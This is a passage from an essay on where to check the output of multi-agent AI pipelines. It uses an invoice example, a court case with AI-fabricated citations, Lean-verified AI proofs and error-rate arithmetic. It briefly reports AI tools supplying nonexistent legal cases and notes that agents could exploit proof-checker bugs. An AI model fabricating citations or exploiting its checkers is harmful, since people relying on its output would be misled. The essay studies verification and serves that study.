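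A step in a pipeline can also be a pipeline with its own end. Suppose agent 1 consists of one program that straightens the scan, another that turns the image into text, and a third that picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank details. Agent 2 relies on the result, so it is the end for this inner pipeline. Comparing the extracted details with the original scan is an end check on the reading of the invoice, but only an intermediate check on the payment.

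The two claims of the end-to-end argument apply separately at each level. The inner pipeline needs the comparison with the scan, because no check on the straightening or on the text can guarantee that the right number is in the right field. For the payment as a whole, the same comparison may only save the company from rejecting a draft later. Two engineers who disagree about whether the comparison is essential may have different tasks in mind.

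The company may itself be one stage in a larger pipeline. If it belongs to a group, the group's accountants combine its payments with those of 30 other subsidiaries, and they treat a payment that the company has fully verified as one more input.

### Owning a check and carrying it out

The person in St. Louis did not compute either checksum, and she could have left the comparison to a program as well. She would still have been responsible for making sure the files were compared. The owner of a check is the one party responsible for making sure a property is checked, whoever does the checking. Several agents and people can do parts of a check, but if it has several owners, each may assume that another has dealt with it.

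The party best able to carry out a check is often not the end. Clark and Blumenthal mention spam filtering, which a mail server may do better than the recipient's computer because the server can compare messages going to many people. They consider this consistent with the end-to-end argument as long as the recipient chose the server.

Clark and Blumenthal contrast their view with that of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the Internet's technical design. The board looked at services that process messages on behalf of one end. Like Clark and Blumenthal, it wanted one end to have explicitly put the service in place. It also wanted the people responsible for the ends to be able to detect and respond to bad behaviour by the service. Clark and Blumenthal reply that most users lack the skill to verify what a program is doing. That is a fair point about people reading their email,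 but a company can compare a sample of payments with its own records and has good reason to.

Ownership is harder to trace when agents from different companies hire one another. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for settling transactions between agents, gives the example of an orchestrator agent that passes a job to a broker agent. The broker passes the booking to a carrier agent, which then exceeds the price limit. According to the paper, there is no canonical answer today as to who bears the failure. Under its proposal, every such handoff would create a new obligation that both agents sign. Each agent's record would reflect its own work as well as whom it chose to hire and on what terms.

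*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability. The word "transfer" could wrongly suggest that the delegator gives up its own responsibility. In the *RAILS* scheme, the carrier is responsible for overspending and the broker is still responsible for having chosen the carrier, so a handoff adds a responsible party without releasing anyone. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains in which agents carry out any instruction that is not plainly forbidden. Each agent then acts as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor", and a small misunderstanding at the top can spread down the chain.

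### Four possible owners

The invoice pipeline has four plausible owners for the end check.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The stage that produced the work, such as agent 4 | Its own input and the draft it made from it | Mistakes already present in its input, and what happens to the draft afterwards |
| The last stage, agent 5 | The exact instruction to the bank, and the bank's reply | The invoice, the order and the deliveries |
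| A dedicated verifier agent | Every record that the company lets it read | Anything outside the records, such as a discount agreed by phone |
| The paying company | Its records, the chairs themselves, and any complaint from the supplier | How each agent reached its answer, unless the agents keep logs |

Agent 4 can check its own draft with little extra work, and it may catch a slip such as a missing digit. But if it used the wrong bank details because it confused two suppliers with similar names, it may well confuse them again when it reviews the draft.

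Agent 5 handles the final instruction and can still hold it back, but it lacks the information to decide when to do so. The company could give it the order and the delivery records, but agent 5 would then both verify and send payments, and a single fault in it could both create a bad payment and approve it.

A separate verifier is the strongest candidate for carrying out the check because it can bring all the records together, so it could reject the second bill for the chairs. But it has no money to repay a loss, and somebody else has to decide what it checks and notice if it stops working.

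That leaves the company as the owner. It loses the money if the check fails, it can find out whether the chairs came, and it can ask the supplier for a refund. It can't sensibly examine thousands of invoices by hand, but an owner doesn't have to make the comparisons itself. However, a company consists of many people, and the purchasing and accounts managers may each assume that the other's department is watching for duplicate bills. The company therefore has to name someone, such as the head of accounts payable, who answers for the check even if software makes every comparison.

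A vendor of such pipelines might offer to cover the cost of wrong payments, which would give it a good reason to check them. But the vendor would learn of many wrong payments only when the company reported them, so the company would still have to check whether it had paid what it owed.

### A brief that nobody checked

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), several people could have made a simple check and nobody did. Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer in federal trial court, represented by lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Lacey and State Farm disagreed about which documents the insurer could withhold as privileged. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle such disputes, and he asked for a short brief on the question.

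Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial and used AI research tools to help produce an outline for a brief. On April 9, 2025, he emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without telling them about the AI. The associate drafted the brief. He verified the cases he had found himself but believed those in the outline were "already cite checked". The K&L Gates partner read the draft and made high-level comments. On April 13, Copeland approved the text and said his firm would finalise and file it. The K&L Gates partner presumed that this would include checking the citations, but Copeland assumed that the people who drafted the brief had already checked them. Copeland signed the brief, and his firm filed it on April 14.

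About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner discovered this because he found the citations persuasive and went to read the decisions. That afternoon, he told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of them. About two hours later they sent a new version without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors. They wrote in their email that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

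Wilner then ordered Copeland or the K&L Gates partner to review every citation personally. Both did, as did the associate, and within three days they had produced nearly identical lists of corrections. So the check was easy enough once Wilner named the people who had to do it.

The two firms' later arguments show how each had relied on the other to check the citations. Ellis George argued that Copeland did not have primary responsibility for the drafting and had assumed that the drafters would check the cases. K&L Gates argued that it had neither signed nor filed the brief and had no reason to doubt its co-counsel. Both assumptions were understandable, but they meant that nobody checked the outline's citations. The handoff on April 9 also left out that software had supplied some of the citations, which was the fact most likely to prompt a check.

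Lacey was the end party in her lawyers' work, since the brief was meant to get her the documents. She could hardly have checked the case law herself, so her lawyers had to. Wilner's own task was to make a correct ruling, and the brief was an input in the middle of it. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

In the C.D. Cal. order of May 5, 2025, Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He blamed Copeland for using AI without disclosing it and K&L Gates for failing to check what it received. He thought sending the second version without adequate disclosure was perhaps the worst part. He struck the briefs and refused Lacey the documents and other relief she had asked for. He also ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm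 could collect the whole sum from either one. Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not penalize any individual lawyer.

### What a signature settles

One of the duties Wilner applied comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Richmond (2025) summarizes in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*. At least one attorney must sign every paper in his or her own name, and a court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. An attorney who presents a paper to the court also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the paper's legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it.

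Who pays for a breach has changed over time. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel*, a trial court had penalised the signing lawyer's firm, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that the penalty belonged to the signer, not the firm. The Court later said in *Business Guides* that a client who signs a paper has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to certify it. The current rule makes the firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances. In Lacey's case the firms paid and the signer did not, the opposite of the 1989 result. These changes affected who bears the consequences of a false citation, but made it no easier or harder to spot.

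Rule 11 is therefore good evidence that a system can assign ownership separately from the work of checking. A lawyer can have an assistant look up the cases and still be responsible for the result. The rule also assigns ownership at a sensible time, just before a court relies on the paper. But it is not evidence that the last person to handle a document is the best person to check it. The associate was already looking up cases in a legal database while he drafted, and could have looked up the outline's cases at the same time. Copeland had a different advantage, because he knew he had used AI.

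A legal duty to check does not guarantee that anyone checks, either. Copeland signed under Rule 11 and had read the State Bar of California's guidance on AI, but still filed the false citations. We can't tell from this case how often the rule works, because judges have little reason to write about briefs whose citations somebody checked.

Suppose the company with the chairs required its head of accounts payable to sign off on each day's payments. She would be responsible for the verification, much as Copeland was. To know it had been done, she would also need a record from the verifier of which orders, deliveries and earlier payments it had compared with each invoice.

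## What an end check compares the result with

A verifier can compare an invoice with orders, deliveries and earlier payments only because somebody recorded them. These records are its references, the independent standards the result has to meet. In the file transfer, the original file was the reference, so the knowledge premise held without extra work: the ends already had what they needed to recognise a right result.

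Most of what agents produce, however, has no original to compare it with. A summary is meant to differ from the report, so it can't be checked for an exact match. A program that a customer orders doesn't exist beforehand, and neither does the right payment for the 40 chairs. Even a careful person at the end with plenty of time may therefore have nothing to check the result against.

### The oracle problem

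Software testers have long had this difficulty, because they have to decide whether a program's output is right. They call whatever makes that decision an oracle, and it may be a person, a table of known answers or another program. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) considered programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle would take too much effort to be practical. People write some of these programs to find answers they don't know, and someone who had an oracle wouldn't need the program. Other programs produce too much output for anyone to check. Sometimes testers judge the output by a mistaken idea of what the program was supposed to do.

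Even without an oracle, a tester can often see that a result is wrong. A payment of minus £4,080 or of £408,000 is wrong whatever the chairs cost. But a payment of £4,180 looks as reasonable as the correct £4,080, so a plausibility test would accept it.

An end check can also compare the result with a second program's output. The researchers who tested compilers with Csmith did this because nobody knew what their random programs should output. When two compilers disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. Agreement was weaker evidence, since both could make the same mistake. AI checkers often share errors too.

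*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passed a test. The tool can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In file transfer, a false alarm causes one more attempt, while a miss leaves the user with a bad copy.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a program has to break 8,051 into prime factors and answers 83 × 97. Finding the factors by trying one prime after another would take 23 divisions to reach 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, plus four small divisions per factor to confirm that it is prime, because every composite number below 100 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the check still takes very little time, while the search can take many computers months.

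An end check can verify a program's prime factorization of 8,051 without anyone knowing the factors beforehand. It multiplies the program's factors, compares the product with 8,051, and tests whether each factor is prime. The primality test catches an incomplete answer, such as the claim that 8,051 is itself prime. Comparing the answer with the question is enough here because the question defines exactly what a correct answer is.

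Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of such checks, called program checking, in the late 1980s. Their checker judges a program's output on one input. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if that output is wrong. It must also run faster than any known method of computing the answer, so it can't just redo the computation and perhaps repeat the same mistake. People can then safely use a program that has bugs, as long as they use only the outputs that pass.

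Checking agent 3's currency conversion takes as much arithmetic as doing it, but ordinary code does that arithmetic more reliably than a language model. A summary of a 60-page contract is harder to check. If the summary gives the notice period as 30 days, a reader can find the clause and compare. To check whether it omits a clause that matters, she has to read the contract and know what the summary is for.

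### A proof that nobody has to trust

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to the ideal. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a mathematician first writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes its proof. Lean turns the proof into small logical steps. A program called the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of rules and accepts the proof only if every step passes. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean is designed around this small trusted component, so everything else that helped to produce the proof can be unreliable.

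On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from a known series of exceptions. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night.

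The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one checker took about 28 minutes on a large machine and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. He also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, the author could have added the conclusion as an axiom and derived it in one step.

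None of these checks depended on the honesty or skill of whoever wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the same strict checks for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for malicious ones, which are written to mislead.

People still have to trust the checkers. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and Breitner reports a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. He had not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. He responded with a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

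That guarantee depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and on the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers. A reader of the Riemann proof therefore doesn't need to trust its author, but does rely on a few programs that are small enough for many people to examine and that others can replace with their own.

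### What the formal statement leaves open

A kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. Lean can't establish that the statement is the one somebody intended, as The Lean Language Reference points out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives an example. It presents two lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The lines look right, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

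Trying to prove the theorem would expose this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded 0 but accidentally added that n must be a multiple of 4. That version follows from a case Fermat settled in the 17th century. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, and a careless reader would think the whole theorem had been proved.

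The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Every number s at which the zeta function is zero must have real part ½, unless s is a negative even number or 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes these two exceptions one at a time to show what each does. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false because the function is zero at −2.

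Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis includes the condition that s is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's construction happens to give about −0.977. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), they recall that the first version of the statement lacked this condition until two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis was true, because the hypothesis requires a real part of 1/2 and the real part of 1 is 1. Only someone who understood both Lean and the zeta function could have seen this danger. Because the value is not 0, the condition turned out to make no difference.

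Even if the statement in the library was correct, Alpöge's code could have proved a different one under the same name, because a definition somewhere in 17 million lines could have changed what the theorem meant. So the Lean community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

Experts can examine a one-line statement thoroughly, but other statements are much longer. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof in 2026, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a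 wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But this evidence about the reference is indirect, and it comes from the result that the reference is supposed to test.

### Manuscripts with and without code

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". Within 24 hours, the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code.

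Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a complete formal proof can't contain an error like this. In an ordinary manuscript, a mathematician or an AI model has to notice it while reading. The two dependent papers were like later stages in a pipeline, where even sound reasoning can't make up for a faulty input.

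Lean code was no guarantee either. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with code, but for around 38 the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code did more. Still, a reader who heard only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture, just as the programmers at M.I.T. assumed that a packet checksum protected their files.

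In all these cases, a reader who suspects a mismatch can go back to the statement, the proof and the paper. But an agent's result may depend on facts that nobody kept.

### A hundred rows out of 343

Xiaofei Zhang works through such a case in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*. A user asks an agent how many accounts were reachable from a particular account during March. The agent queries a database, and 343 accounts match. The database returns results in pages, so the agent receives only the first 100 rows and a note that the total is 343. A simple program can use the note to confirm the answer "343" and reject "100".

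Many tools return only the first page of results without indicating that there are more. The agent would then receive 100 well-formed rows and no note, exactly what it would receive if only 100 accounts had matched. A check that uses only the rows must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A better model or a more careful check of the rows would not help, because the tool did not return the information that distinguishes the two cases.

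If the tool offers further pages, the agent can keep requesting them until there are no more rows. It then relies on the tool to report correctly that no rows remain, so that fact still comes from the database. If the tool stops at 100 rows, asking again will return the same 100.

Running the query again later is not a reliable substitute. Zhang notes that the data may have changed, that some tools can't repeat a request, and that a step that uses a language model may give a different answer each time. Repeating a large query also doubles the computation. If the database overwrites old data, no later query can recover what it contained on March 1.

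Zhang's rule for deciding what an incomplete result supports comes from database theory. Take every full result that is consistent with the rows delivered and the facts reported about them. A claim is certain only if it holds in all of them. For the 100 rows and the total of 343, this gives:

- "There are 343 accounts" is certain, because every possible full result has 343 rows.
- "No account in Ohio was reachable" is not certain, even if none of the 100 rows is from Ohio, because 243 rows are missing.
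- If 12 of the 100 rows meet some further condition, the number in the full result lies between 12 and 12 + 243 = 255.

Without the reported total, the last range would have no upper limit. The agent could still truthfully make the weaker claim "at least 12".

### Who can establish what

The answer "343 accounts" contains several claims that can fail separately. Zhang calls them obligations and lists nine, because an answer may also be saved, challenged or acted on.

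| Obligation | In the example | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | "During March" means when a contact happened, not when someone recorded it | The user, perhaps after a question from the agent |
| Admissibility | The query names a real account and real fields | An ordinary program |
| Execution correctness | The database used the data as recorded on March 1 | The data system |
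| Evidence | The result contains 100 of 343 rows, and the total is exact | The data system |
| Claim faithfulness | "343" follows from the result and "100" does not | An ordinary program with the right records |
| Selectivity | The agent asks what "during March" means if different readings give different numbers | A policy for when to answer, tested over many requests |
| Temporal validity | After a correction on March 10, the system flags the saved answer | A system that has kept the history |
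| Interaction stability | "Are you sure it isn't 100?" does not change the answer | The agent, with a record of the evidence for its answer |
| Safe effects and release | A fraud report based on the answer goes out once, to authorised readers | The software that carries out the action |

Two of these obligations, execution correctness and evidence, concern facts that arise inside the data system while it runs the query. Temporal validity also depends on the data system. Checking whether a correction changes any row in a saved answer is not enough, because a correction can also add rows. For example, the March 10 correction might add a missing contact, and with it a 344th account. The count would then be wrong even though every row in the saved answer was still right.

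Intent fidelity is the hardest to verify because no component inside the data system can do it. The system can verify that 343 is the correct result of the query, but not that the query matches what the user wanted to know. The kernel has the same limitation when it checks a proof against a formal statement. In both cases, a person has to compare the query or statement with an intended meaning that exists only in people's minds or in ordinary language.

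Better information can narrow the gap. Zhang cites one study, on a single dataset, in which a short document defining the business's terms raised the accuracy of database queries by 17 to 23 percentage points. He also suggests that an agent record its assumptions so the user can confirm or correct them. It could run several plausible readings of a question and ask the user only if the answers differ materially. If both readings of "during March" give 343, the agent needn't ask.

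### Records made at the source

"Record at the source" is one of Zhang's design principles. The component that does the work should record the facts that decide whether a claim is supported, such as how complete the result is and which version of the data it came from. Software that runs later can enforce requirements based on these facts but can't reconstruct the facts themselves. Zhang would enforce the requirements at commit points, before a claim is released or an action becomes irreversible.

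This changes what the end-to-end argument implies for the middle of a pipeline. Leaving out a packet checksum causes some retries, because the comparison at the end still catches the damage, but without the row total, the end check may accept a wrong answer. The data system doesn't have to evaluate the answer, so the check can stay at the end, as claim (a) requires. But claim (b), that everything before the end check affects only performance, doesn't extend to the records that the end check needs, because correctness depends on them.

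The file transfer in the 1984 paper also depended on such a record. Saltzer and colleagues store the checksum with the file, partly to protect against a disk that later returns wrong data. The checksum is useful because someone recorded it while the file was still good. If the program on A computed a checksum only when the transfer began, it might read damaged data from the disk and compute the checksum of that. B's copy would match, and the program would report success despite the damage.

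A record of a fact is essential only when the end has no other way to get that fact. If agent 3 fails to record the exchange rate it used, for example, the company can look up the official rate for that day, so recording the rate mainly saves time.

Records can also be wrong, and people or programs can ignore them. If the database total is 100 by mistake, a program checking the agent's claim against it will accept "100". If the database total is 343 but nothing blocks an answer of 100, the wrong answer still gets through. Zhang therefore wants a gate that acts on each recorded condition, and a list of the trusted components behind each guarantee.

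### The purchase order and the delivery record

For the 40 chairs, the purchase order plays much the same part as the formal statement of a theorem. It is short, the company wrote it before the invoice arrived, and the supplier can't change it. The delivery record shows what came, and the payment ledger shows what the company has already paid for. From these, a simple program can calculate what the company owes:

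amount due = price on the order × (quantity delivered − quantity already paid for)

For the first invoice, the amount due is €120 × (40 − 0) = €4,800. For the duplicate, it is €120 × (40 − 40) = €0, so the check rejects it even though every detail on the invoice is correct. If only 38 chairs had arrived, the amount due on the first invoice would be €4,560.

The program can calculate this only if somebody counted the chairs when they arrived. Two months later they may be spread over three floors, among older chairs of the same model, and nobody will be able to tell whether the lorry brought 38 or 40. The invoice shows how many the supplier billed for, which may differ from how many arrived. Agent 5 would have no way to find out, even if it were the most capable model available. The person at the loading bay could have recorded the number in a few seconds.

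The references also have to be independent of the result. Suppose agent 2 finds no purchase order for an invoice and creates one from the invoice's details. The two will match even if the company never ordered anything. Good software would mark the order as missing and hold the payment until someone in the company explained why.

Checking against a complete set of records can still miss errors. The formula leaves out the 2% discount at the foot of the invoice because the purchase order doesn't mention it, so the verifier must also compare agent 1's reading with the scan. If a manager wanted 14 chairs but someone typed 40, the order, the delivery and the invoice will all agree, and only the manager can tell that the number is wrong. She should confirm the order before it goes to the supplier, because rejecting the invoice later won't undo the purchase.

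The bank audit that Saltzer and colleagues mention relies on records in the same way, although their paper doesn't discuss what the auditor compares. Suppose a customer withdraws £100 and the clerk debits a neighbour's account. The bank's totals won't reveal the mistake, because the bank should hold £100 less and it does. An auditor can find the error if the customer's withdrawal slip shows the right account number, or if the neighbour complains. The audit may let the bank use a cheaper database method, but the bank must still keep the slips, because the audit needs them to find errors like this.

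## When earlier checks save cost and when they change correctness

A company with good records can check its payments at the end. According to claim (b), earlier checks then make the work cheaper but can't make the accepted result more correct. Simple arithmetic shows how much they can save and how good the end check has to be for the claim to hold.

Suppose a pipeline has n stages, each stage works correctly with probability p, and one error anywhere makes the final result wrong. Assume also that:

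- errors are independent, so a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at another more likely;
- retries are independent, so a stage that has just failed succeeds next time with the same probability p;
- checks raise no false alarms, so they never reject correct work.

One run of the pipeline then gives a right result with probability P = pⁿ.

### What restarting costs

If there is only an end check, and it catches every error, the pipeline starts again from the beginning after each rejection. It needs 1/P attempts on average, and each attempt runs all n stages, so a right result takes n/P stage runs. If a perfect check follows every stage instead, only the stage that failed has to run again, and the average is n/p. For p = 0.95:

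| | 10 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run is right, P | 60% | 0.6% |
| Stage runs with an end check only, n/P | 16.7 | about 16,900 |
| Stage runs with a check at every stage, n/p | 10.5 | 105 |

For ten stages the earlier checks save about a third of the work. For a hundred they save more than 99% of it.

Saltzer and colleagues describe the same effect for a network that drops one message in a hundred. The chance that all of a file's packets arrive falls exponentially with the file's length, so the expected time to send it grows exponentially. By the formula above, a file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts if the whole file were resent after each failure, whereas resending only the lost packets would take about 1,010 packet transmissions in all. Saltzer and colleagues therefore argue that the lower levels should do some checking but need not provide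 "perfect" reliability.

A few checks can prevent most of the repeated work. Putting one after every tenth stage of the 100-stage pipeline cuts the average number of stage runs from 16,900 to 167. The application can make these checks itself. Saltzer and colleagues suggest that the receiving program could periodically compute a checksum of the part of the file it has already received, so that the sender resends only the damaged portion.

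Checks also take work, so in the ten-stage pipeline, a check at every stage reduces total work only if it takes less than about 59% of the work of running a stage. Moors mentions network bridges that adjust to this trade-off. They forward each frame of data without waiting to check it while errors are rare, and hold each frame until they have checked it when errors become common.

None of this contradicts claim (b). With a perfect end check, the accepted result is right after 105 stage runs or after 16,900.

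### An end check that misses some errors

Moors points out that no integrity check catches everything. Let b be the end check's miss rate, the share of wrong results it accepts. Suppose b is 1% and nobody checks the stages.

Out of 10,000 runs of the 100-stage pipeline, about 59 are right and 9,941 are wrong. The end check accepts the 59 right results and 1% of the wrong ones, which is 99. So 63% of the results it accepts are wrong. Out of 10,000 runs of the ten-stage pipeline, 5,987 are right and 4,013 are wrong, and the check accepts 40 of the wrong ones, so only 0.7% of the accepted results are wrong. The general formula is:

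share of accepted results that are wrong = b(1 − P) / (P + b(1 − P))

The same check is good enough for one pipeline and useless for the other because its usefulness depends on how b, the share of wrong results it misses, compares with P, the share of results that are right when they reach it. If P is small, most results reaching the check are wrong, and even a small share of them slipping through can outnumber the right ones. To keep wrong results below 1% of those accepted from the 100-stage pipeline, the check could miss no more than about one wrong result in 16,600.

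Now each stage gets its own check, which is much worse than the end check and misses one error in ten. A stage repeats its work until its check accepts it. Of every 1,000 attempts at a stage, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and 5 of the wrong ones pass, so 99.5% of the accepted work is right. Over 100 stages, P rises from 0.6% to about 59%. With the same end check, only about 0.7% of released results are now wrong.

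So these mediocre intermediate checks reduce released errors from 63% to 0.7%, which makes claim (b) false for this pipeline. Claim (a) still holds, since 41% of the results would be wrong without the end check.

Run counts are also misleading when the end check accepts some wrong results. With the end check alone, the 100-stage pipeline takes about 6,300 stage runs per accepted result. This is fewer than 16,900 because the pipeline often stops at a wrong result.

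This problem hardly arises in a file transfer, because a 64-bit checksum misses so few damaged files. The share of accepted files that are damaged would become noticeable only if P were nearly as small as the checksum's miss rate, and by then the user would have given up waiting for a good copy. The invoice pipeline has only five stages, but its end check is probably far weaker than a checksum. With p = 0.95 and b = 1%, about 3 in every 1,000 payments that pass would be wrong. Stage checks that miss one error in ten would reduce that to about 0.3 in every 1,000.

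### Miss rates that depend on the stage

A miss rate of 1% is optimistic for checks that rely on a language model's judgement. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured miss rates in a pipeline of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer) that wrote financial reports. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40%, and ran the remaining agents on the result. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked each agent's output for suspicious claims, without access to the company filings.

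GPT-4o caught 72% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 51% in the final report. A program that compared the figures with the correct ones did better, but its rate also fell, from 92% to 67%. The agents had transformed the wrong figures by then, turning a false cost, for example, into a growth rate and then into part of a sentence about supply problems.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the best of the others that Singh and Pawar tried caught 87% of the errors at the first stage. But the decline in detection along the pipeline matters for claim (b) whatever the model. The arithmetic above treats b as a fixed property of the end check, but if an error becomes harder to recognise at each stage, an early check may catch one that the end check would have missed. At a miss rate of 49%, a quarter of the results accepted from the ten-stage pipeline would be wrong.

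The final error rate also depends heavily on which errors each check looks for. In the calculation above, each check tests only its own stage's work, so an error it misses is never corrected. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model checks that look for errors inherited from any earlier stage, so a later check can still catch an error that one check misses. With a 10% chance of a new error at each stage and checks that catch and repair 60% of inherited errors, 15.6% of results are wrong after either 25 or 100 stages. At the same rates, if the checks tested only their own stage's work, nearly 99% would be wrong after 100 stages.

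These figures come from formulas and simulations, not from real agents. They suggest that agent 4 should compare its draft with the invoice and the order as well as with what agent 3 gave it. Even if the checks in Anand and Singh's model caught every inherited error, 10% of the results would still be wrong, because nothing checks the last stage's own work. That again supports claim (a).

### A network card that damaged nine packets in ten

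A bad component can overwhelm a good check. The blog post *Great moments in probability* (2008) describes two programmers testing server software on very cheap computers around 1999. One computer started normally from a CD but failed whenever it used a copy of their system received over the network. Its network card was damaging about nine packets in ten.

TCP, the protocol that carried the file, discarded packets with wrong checksums, and the sender resent them. The only symptom was that a card capable of 100 megabits a second delivered about 10. Cards of both speeds were common, so the programmers didn't think much of it.

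TCP's checksum has 16 bits, so it misses about one random error in 65,536. With P = 0.1 and b = 1/65,536, the formula gives one damaged packet in every 7,300 the computer accepted. The 12-megabyte file was about 8,000 packets, so it would contain 1.1 damaged packets on average, and about two transfers in three would contain at least one. The post's estimate of virtually every transfer is a little too high for its own figures.

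On a card that damaged one packet in a thousand, the same checksum would have let a bad file through only about once in 8,000 transfers. A checksum of the whole file, computed after the transfer, would have caught nearly all the bad copies from either card.

*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes a similar fault at Twitter. A network switch was damaging packets. Most of the damaged packets were discarded, which slowed the network, but at least one got through with valid checksums and put bad data in a cache, a store of frequently used data. Replacing the switch didn't stop the errors, which continued until engineers cleared the cache. An operating system bug was also involved.

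In both cases, the retries hid how bad the component had become. Counting them would have shown that most packets were failing. A company that lets its agents retry should also count the rejections at each stage, even if the final payments look right.

### Finding the faulty stage

The programmers with the bad card had an end check of a kind, because the damaged system failed to unpack when the computer tried to start it. But another system started from the same disk without trouble, so the failure led them to wrongly blame their own system image.

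Moors notes that end-to-end checks can reveal that some component is misbehaving but often can't identify which one to replace, whereas a local check can. Similarly, *VReAct* argues that if an agent's checks aren't tied to particular stages, a rejection can't show which stage failed, so recovery means starting over.

How much does location save? Suppose the only check is at the end, but it identifies the first faulty stage, and the pipeline has kept the output of every stage. Work can then resume at the fault. A stage fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds, and each failure means repeating that stage and all the later ones. Adding this up over all the stages gives an average of

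n + (1 − p)n(n + 1) / 2p

stage runs. For 100 stages and p = 0.95 that is 366, against 16,900 for full restarts and 105 with a check at every stage. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing where to restart, and an end check can provide that if it has the intermediate results to examine.

Suppose the end check in the invoice pipeline rejects a draft payment of £5,647 because the company owes £4,080. If the agents saved their outputs, the company can see that agent 1 read £4,800 correctly and that agent 3 divided by 0.85 when it should have multiplied. It can then rerun only agents 3 and 4. If they saved only the draft, the company has to rerun everything, and it won't know which agent to fix.

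An agent may be no better at finding the fault. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues, which found that language models can repair an error once they have its location but can't reliably find it. Newer models may do better, but a stage check supplies the location without a search.

### Retries that repeat the mistake

Restarting helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. A file transfer usually can, since a stray electrical fault probably won't recur on the second attempt. But an agent that misreads a smudged 8 as a 3 may misread it every time.

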